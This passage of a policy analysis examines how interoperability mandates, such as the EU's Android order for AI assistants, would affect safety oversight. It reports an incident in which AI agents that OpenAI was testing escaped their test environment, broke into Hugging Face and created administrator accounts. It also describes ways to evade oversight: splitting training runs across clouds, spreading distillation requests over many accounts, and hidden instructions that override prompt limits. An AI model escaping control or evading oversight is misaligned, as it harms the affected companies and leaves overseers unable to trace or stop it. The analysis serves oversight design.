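Meta has simpler options. It could offer the old interface and give Meta AI a better place in the app, since the order puts rivals back among the user's contacts but does not entitle them to a button on the main screen. It could also wait, because the order ends by June 2029 even if the Commission has not finished.

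The certificates give Google its best opportunities to obstruct rivals. It could write demanding terms, ask for more documents late in the four weeks, or treat each major update of a rival's assistant as a new product. The final terms will need to specify which updates require a new examination. For rivals' own models on the phone, the decision also exempts functions that only internal parts of the operating system can use. Google could move a function into such a part, and the Commission would then have to decide whether Gemini was still benefiting from it.

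Google can also blame other manufacturers for delays. When the DMA required screens on which users choose a browser and a search engine, Google argued that it did not control how manufacturers introduced them, and full compliance came about a year late. The Android order makes Google responsible for every manufacturer's phones, which should weaken that argument.

The order also still allows manufacturers to preinstall an assistant, make it the default and sell that position to the highest bidder. The July measures don't require anyone to tell users that they have a choice. The thirty-person firm could pass every test, match Gemini on all 11 features and still depend on customers to find its app and change the settings on their phones.

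## What each mandate would do to safety oversight

An assistant that passes Google's examination can read its user's messages and operate their other apps, and it could use that access to steal from people. Safety oversight consists of four jobs: knowing who is using an AI system, seeing harmful use, stopping it and tracing it afterwards. Each layer of the stack does part of this today.

| Who | Knowing the user | Seeing harm | Stopping it | Tracing it |
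|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Account holder and payment details | Number of chips and network traffic, rarely the content | Closes the account | Billing and network records |
| Developer that hosts a model | API customer, often not that customer's own users | Every request and answer | Bans the account or withdraws the model | Stored requests, for as long as it keeps them |
| Service that an agent visits | Whoever the access token stands for | Actions on that service only | Cancels the token | Its own log |
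| Owner of a phone's operating system | The app's developer | The permissions an app uses, not what its servers do with the data | Disables the app remotely | Limited records |

The developer that hosts a model can see the most, because every request passes through its servers. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computers, nobody else sees the requests, and only the services the model connects to can notice a problem.

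### Customer checks and large training runs

A cloud company can verify its customers' identities, as a bank does before opening an account. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any that trained a large model with potential for malicious hacking. The EU instead requires the developer to notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10^25 computing operations. Models above that threshold also carry extra safety duties (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, *AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026).

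If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, reaching the threshold takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for a month, and costs about $24 million at $3.50 per chip-hour. A developer could do half the training on one cloud, then copy the half-trained model to another and finish there. Each cloud company would see only half the run and, if it applied the same threshold, would have no reason to report it.

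A switching rule would barely change a developer's incentive to split a training run among cloud companies. It might save the developer a few hundred dollars in transfer fees, too little to influence anyone spending $24 million. Splitting a run affects oversight only where the cloud companies do the reporting. There, a lower reporting threshold and a customer number shared by all the companies would let an official add the pieces together.

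A duty to rent out computing capacity needs more careful drafting. If the law orders a chip owner to rent to entrants, it also has to let the owner check their identity and turn away those who fail. Resale is a second problem, because the owner will have checked the entrant but not the people who end up using the chips. The drafters could ban resale, or require resellers to make the same checks and keep the records.

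The chip owner could also use the checks to stall its rivals, for example by taking three weeks over each one during a shortage. A regulator can detect this fairly easily by comparing the owner's approval times for entrants with those for customers who pay full price.

### A duty to supply and a right to refuse

Developers that host models use software called classifiers to check requests and answers for signs of fraud, hacking or weapons work. They ban accounts, and some publish reports on the misuse they find. They also give powerful models to a few testers before selling them widely. OpenAI's trusted access programme, for instance, gives approved security teams fuller use of its models' hacking capabilities.

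The neutrality rule that Ramzanali and Rajan proposed would let developers keep refusing criminals and fraudsters. But developers would have difficulty proving that an account is dangerous, because classifiers make mistakes and very few accounts are. Suppose 100 of a developer's million accounts are harmful. A classifier that catches 90 of those and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest would flag about 1,000 harmless accounts.

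| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | About 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 flagged accounts, about 8 percent, are harmful. If the law requires proof before a ban, those 90 users keep their access while staff review the cases. If it allows bans without review, about 1,000 honest customers lose their supplier, and a developer that wants to get rid of a competitor can hide that ban among the mistaken ones.

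A supply duty could let the developer suspend an account immediately, provided that it gives reasons within a few days and an outsider hears appeals. The notice period that might have helped Windsurf would not apply to these suspensions. The regulator could also look for patterns in suspensions and appeals. If a developer suspends 0.1 percent of its ordinary customers but 2 percent of those with competing apps, and most of the suspended competitors win their appeals, safety is probably not the reason.

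Staged release conflicts with a rule that the API and the developer's own app must get each model on the same day. A compromise would let developers stage access by criteria that anyone could meet, such as a verified identity or a job defending computer networks, but not by whether the customer competes with them.

Apps built on a model also hide their users from its developer. If the thirty-person firm's assistant has 10,000 users and one of them tries to write malware, the developer sees one account and has to cut off all 10,000 or nobody. The firm could attach a unique user code to each request, so the developer could block one user without learning anyone's name. A supply duty could make this a condition of access.

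When a rival copies a model through distillation, the original developer cannot see how the copy is used. The rival holds the copy's weights, can leave out the original's safeguards, and can publish the result. Distillation is also difficult to detect. A rival that wants 500,000 answers can spread its requests over 100 accounts for 30 days, so that each account sends about 167 a day, as many as a small customer-service app. A supply duty would make detection harder if it stopped developers from asking who is behind an account or comparing accounts with one another. If developers could still do both, copying would be no easier than it is now.

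Requiring developers to publish model weights would damage oversight the most. Developers could no longer see who was using the model, notice misuse or stop it, and a later change in the law could not bring the copies back.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The evaluation group METR counted about 700 agents in the attack, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The attack shows what tracing and stopping agents involves when two companies each hold half of the records. It is not evidence that interoperability mandates make such events more likely, because no mandate was involved and the agents were not serving a customer.

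| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 May | Start of the internal testing to which OpenAI staff later traced the attack |
| 9 July | The agents enter Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems |
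| 20 July | The two companies find that their records contain the same stolen credentials |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family of models |

The first two dates come from Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face* (2026), and most of the later ones come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

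Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events, which staff pieced together in hours using AI tools, when the work would usually take days. The logs were good enough to show what the attacker had done, but not who it was. Hugging Face could not tell whether the agents ran on a company's hosted model or on one that anyone can download.

OpenAI held the other half of the evidence, and connecting the two halves took eleven days from the break-in. OpenAI's first public statement (OpenAI, 2026) said that its security team had discovered the unusual activity, but the technical report acknowledges that nothing about the 19 July alert pointed to Hugging Face at the time. OpenAI made the connection a day later, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and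 its records contained the name of an OpenAI system and an outside account that the agents had used. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI might not have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis.

An agent registry would not have identified the agents in this attack, because nobody had authorised them to be on the internet. At most, Hugging Face would have learned that they were unregistered. A shared system for reporting incidents might have helped more. One of Senator Warner's other bills, the Secure AI Development Act, would set up a voluntary one, and he cited the attack when he introduced his package of bills.

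Each company could shut off only what it controlled. Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, stopped the test, and then took the model out of use and encrypted it. Although OpenAI held every copy, it did not find the last related version until 29 July. If other companies had held the weights, OpenAI could have stopped only its own copies.

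### Agents that pass work to one another

Open agent protocols split the records further. Suppose a user asks the thirty-person firm's assistant to rebook a cancelled trip. The assistant hands the job to an airline's agent, which runs on a different model and charges the user's card.

| Company | What it can see |
|---|---|
| The assistant's maker | The user's request and the instruction to the airline's agent |
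| Developer of the assistant's model | The assistant's text, usually without the user's name |
| The airline | A request from an outside assistant |
| Developer of the airline's model | The airline agent's text |
| The card company | A charge of $480 |

If the money goes to a fraudster, each of the five may hold a record that looks ordinary. A single company that supplied the assistant, the models and the payment service could see the whole sequence if it checked. A right to combine products from different companies removes that overall view. Nannini and colleagues note that an agent's provider and its model's provider may be separate firms with separate legal duties, and they list transparency across such chains among the unsolved problems of complying with EU law. They also conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour changes in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's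 essential requirements.

A shared reference number would fix much of this. The assistant creates a number for the task, and each company passes it on and stores it with the time and the action. Engineers already trace requests this way inside a single company's systems. The method works only if nearly every company takes part. If each of the five companies has a 90 percent chance of still holding its record, an investigator can rebuild the whole chain 59 percent of the time. At 99 percent each, the figure is 95 percent. A mandate to open interfaces should therefore also require these records and set how long companies must keep them.

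The number puts privacy at risk because companies could use it to combine what they know about a person. Creating a new number for each task would limit this, as would a rule that only an investigator with legal authority may join the records.

Revocation also gets harder when agents pass work along a chain. The user can cancel the assistant's access token, but the airline's agent may hold a separate one. If that second token lasts 30 days, the agent can keep acting for up to a month. If it lasts 15 minutes and can be renewed only while the first token is valid, cancelling the first stops the whole chain within 15 minutes.

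Limits on spending or access belong in the token too, or in other software outside the model. A seller's hidden instructions may cause a model to ignore a $50 limit stated only in its prompt, but they cannot change a limit that the shop's server enforces. The Senate's AI AGENT Act would have NIST identify standards for verifying agents, limiting what users consent to and revoking that consent.

### What an assistant can see on a phone

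WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender's and the recipient's phones can read them. An assistant with access to the recipient's screen reads them once the phone has decoded them, and it may send the text to its maker's servers. The recipient has agreed to this, but the sender probably does not know. The Android order increases the number of companies that may hold such data, though the risk already exists with Gemini.

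Opening Android to rival assistants also reduces what Google can see. Google knows what its own servers do with data from Gemini, but with a rival assistant it sees only which permissions the app uses. It can then only vet the assistant beforehand or suspend it afterwards, so the argument over the Android order is mostly about vetting.

### A way to judge security objections

Landis and colleagues sort claims that interoperability harms security into three kinds.

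| Concern | Situation | Example | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | The systems cannot yet connect without weakening a technical protection | Encrypted messages between WhatsApp and a rival service | Technical work, which outside experts can judge |
| Vetting | Outsiders can already connect, and the owner decides which ones it admits | Apple's checks on iPhone apps | A comparison with the risks the owner already accepts |
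| Hybrid | The owner's product uses a function that is closed to outsiders | The iPhone's payment functions, once reserved for Apple Pay | Both |

They then ask four questions about each claim:

1. How does opening the system clash with the company's economic incentives?
2. How far does the security argument line up with those incentives?
3. What would the company have to change to let others connect?
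4. What trade-offs between security and other goals does the company make already, and what would they be afterwards?

Landis and colleagues warn that companies can most easily bend claims about vetting to suit their business, because deciding whom to trust is rarely a purely technical question. Apple checks iPhone apps far more strictly than Mac software, which developers can distribute from their own websites after an automated check. For apps that EU users install from outside its store, Apple introduced a yearly fee of 50 cents for each installation above one million, and counted updates as installations. A developer could save money by not releasing updates, which would leave security holes unfixed.

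Hybrid cases give the owner the most power, but far fewer companies ask for such access than publish apps, so the owner can examine each company more closely.

### Google's objections to the Android order

The Android order is a hybrid case under this classification. Opening the features ends Gemini's exclusive use of them, so Google benefits commercially from arguing that security requires it to keep control. That is a reason to scrutinize Google's objections, but some of them are sound.

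*Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026) sets out the objections on behalf of Android's security team. The strongest is that any app can receive ambient data, the live stream from the microphone, camera and screen, without a certificate. The Commission answers that rivals face the same user-consent conditions as Google. But consent offers little protection when a scammer is on the phone telling the victim what to press. Adding ambient data to the features that need a certificate would meet the objection, and if an independent body issued the certificates, Google would gain no power over its rivals.

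They also object to the requirement that users be able to bypass certification and give any app powers such as screen automation. Without the bypass, users could not choose an assistant that Google had turned down. But scammers would obviously try to exploit the bypass. A one-day wait before the permission takes effect would preserve users' choice and make it much harder to rush a victim through the steps.

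Other parts of the case are weaker. Kleidermacher and Liderman cite $442 billion lost to scams in one year and surveys of how often people receive scam calls and texts. Those scams reach people under the present rules, and the figures do not show how many more the order would cause. They write that outside certifiers could admit apps "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers", but Wolters Kluwer reports that Google approves the certifiers and can revoke a certificate.

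Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* points out that assistants already use Android's capabilities safely because phone makers help to vet them. Outside assistants can therefore be given access safely, and the dispute is over who vets them. Google wants to keep the final say on approval, suspension and revocation. This demand deserves the most distrust because it would let Google decide which competitors may match Gemini.

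Google's supporters have interests too. Several of the twelve outside experts who signed the post work for companies that sell testing and certification, such as DEKRA and SGS. Apple, which could face a similar order, called the draft "a privacy and security disaster", according to Tech Policy Press' *Google and Apple's Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-In on Security and Privacy*. On the other side, the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, called Google's arguments overstated and wants the same duties for Apple. These interests don't make the point about the microphone wrong.

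### The EPICENTER paper

Writing for EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, Năsulea and Năsulea (2026) argued more broadly in *The DMA Compliance Trap* that the order would bring EU laws into conflict with one another. They wrote in April, three months before the order was final.

One conflict is with the Cyber Resilience Act, which they read as requiring "least privilege", meaning that a program should get only the access it needs. They call this irreconcilable with giving rivals the same access as Gemini, which overstates the problem. A rival that does the same job as Gemini needs the same access, so any access that is excessive for the rival is also excessive for Gemini. They are right that each additional company with access gives attackers another target, though a user who installs one assistant is exposed mainly through that one.

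They also compare the order with the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, when a faulty update from the security company crashed computers around the world. CrowdStrike's software ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Under the Android order, assistants request actions from the operating system, so a broken assistant should not crash the phone.

Their argument that sharing search data conflicts with EU privacy law is stronger. They report that the anonymisation method Google proposed in an American court case left out about 99 percent of queries. Google had an interest in sharing as little as possible, so the figure probably exaggerates the conflict, but the conflict is real. They also cite a review by the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, which found that developers were already asking for access to full message histories. That finding supports limiting each assistant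 to the data its functions need.

The paper proposed tiered access. Ordinary app functions would be open to everyone, while access to the microphone, the screen and the phone's AI hardware would require a security certificate based on an independent audit. The July order adopted part of this idea by requiring certificates for five features. It also requires the user's consent, which addresses the paper's objection that regulators were deciding for users. The paper's proposal for the microphone was stricter than the Commission's. Although the paper opposed the Commission's approach, the independent audits it proposed would leave Google with less control than Google now demands.

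### Who should be able to refuse a rival?

| Who refuses | Strength | Failure to expect |
|---|---|---|
| The incumbent | Knows the system and can act within minutes | Keeps out competitors, or wears them down with conditions |
| An independent certifier | Has no competing product | Passes too many, because applicants choose and pay it |
| A public registry | One removal applies on every platform | Confirms who runs an agent, not how the agent behaves |

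An incumbent can limit access without openly refusing anyone. FSFE's *DMA* (2026), a free-software association's comment on the April draft, warned that Google could still make developers register with it and sign an agreement first. Such agreements can restrict what developers build and how they distribute it, and require them to preinstall certain services. The final order forbids commercial conditions for the five certified features, but a dispute seems likely over whether a registration agreement counts as one.

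Certifiers have the opposite weakness, an incentive to be too lenient. Suppose one certifier fails 30 percent of applicants, another fails 10 percent, and both charge the same fee. A developer with a shaky product will go to the second, and the first will lose business until it relaxes its standards. A regulator can prevent this by collecting the fees itself and assigning each applicant to a certifier. It also needs a precise test, because otherwise two careful certifiers could disagree about the same assistant. Part 68 worked because laboratories could measure a telephone's voltage. Kleidermacher and Liderman note that the European standard for AI security issued in December 2025 does not yet address the particular risks of agents.

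A public registry can work well for verifying identity. In 2017, Britain ordered its large banks to build standard interfaces through which other companies could reach customers' accounts. Landis and colleagues record that the banks raised security concerns and that the mandate went ahead. The financial regulator authorises the companies that connect, so a bank does not choose which competitors to admit. But a registered agent can still follow hidden instructions on a web page. Under the Senate bill's June draft, providers could also register by vouching for themselves, and a fraudster could easily do the same.

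Oversight could be shared among a registry that establishes who is responsible for an agent, a certifier that tests how it behaves, and the incumbent, which would keep an emergency power to suspend it. Suspension has to be immediate, because the agents in July moved through several of Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, faster than any appeal could have been decided. It also has to be temporary. The incumbent could have three days to give its reasons and the certifier two weeks to decide, after which access would resume unless the certifier agreed with the suspension.

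### Where openness helps

An official interface can make agents easier to monitor. When Perplexity's Comet uses a shop through the customer's own browser, the shop may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. An agent that uses its own token to connect through the interface has a name, permissions and a log, and the shop can cut it off without locking out the customer.

Oversight by a single company also depends on what that company notices. OpenAI had every technical means of watching its own agents, but the alert that started its investigation came ten days after they had entered Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had detected and contained the break-in several days before that alert, partly because it was the victim. Still, the attack was traceable because a second company had its own records.

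Hugging Face also found that relying on hosted models can hinder defenders. When its staff sent the attack logs to leading commercial models for analysis, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, and ran it on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the attack.

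A common request format would not have solved that problem, since more than one provider's filters blocked the work. Hugging Face needed a model that no provider could switch off, and an attacker can use the same kind of model without any filters. Its staff did not treat the episode as an argument against safety measures on hosted models. They advised other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. Developers could reduce the need for this by approving security teams in advance, which requires a programme open to any qualified team, including competitors' teams.
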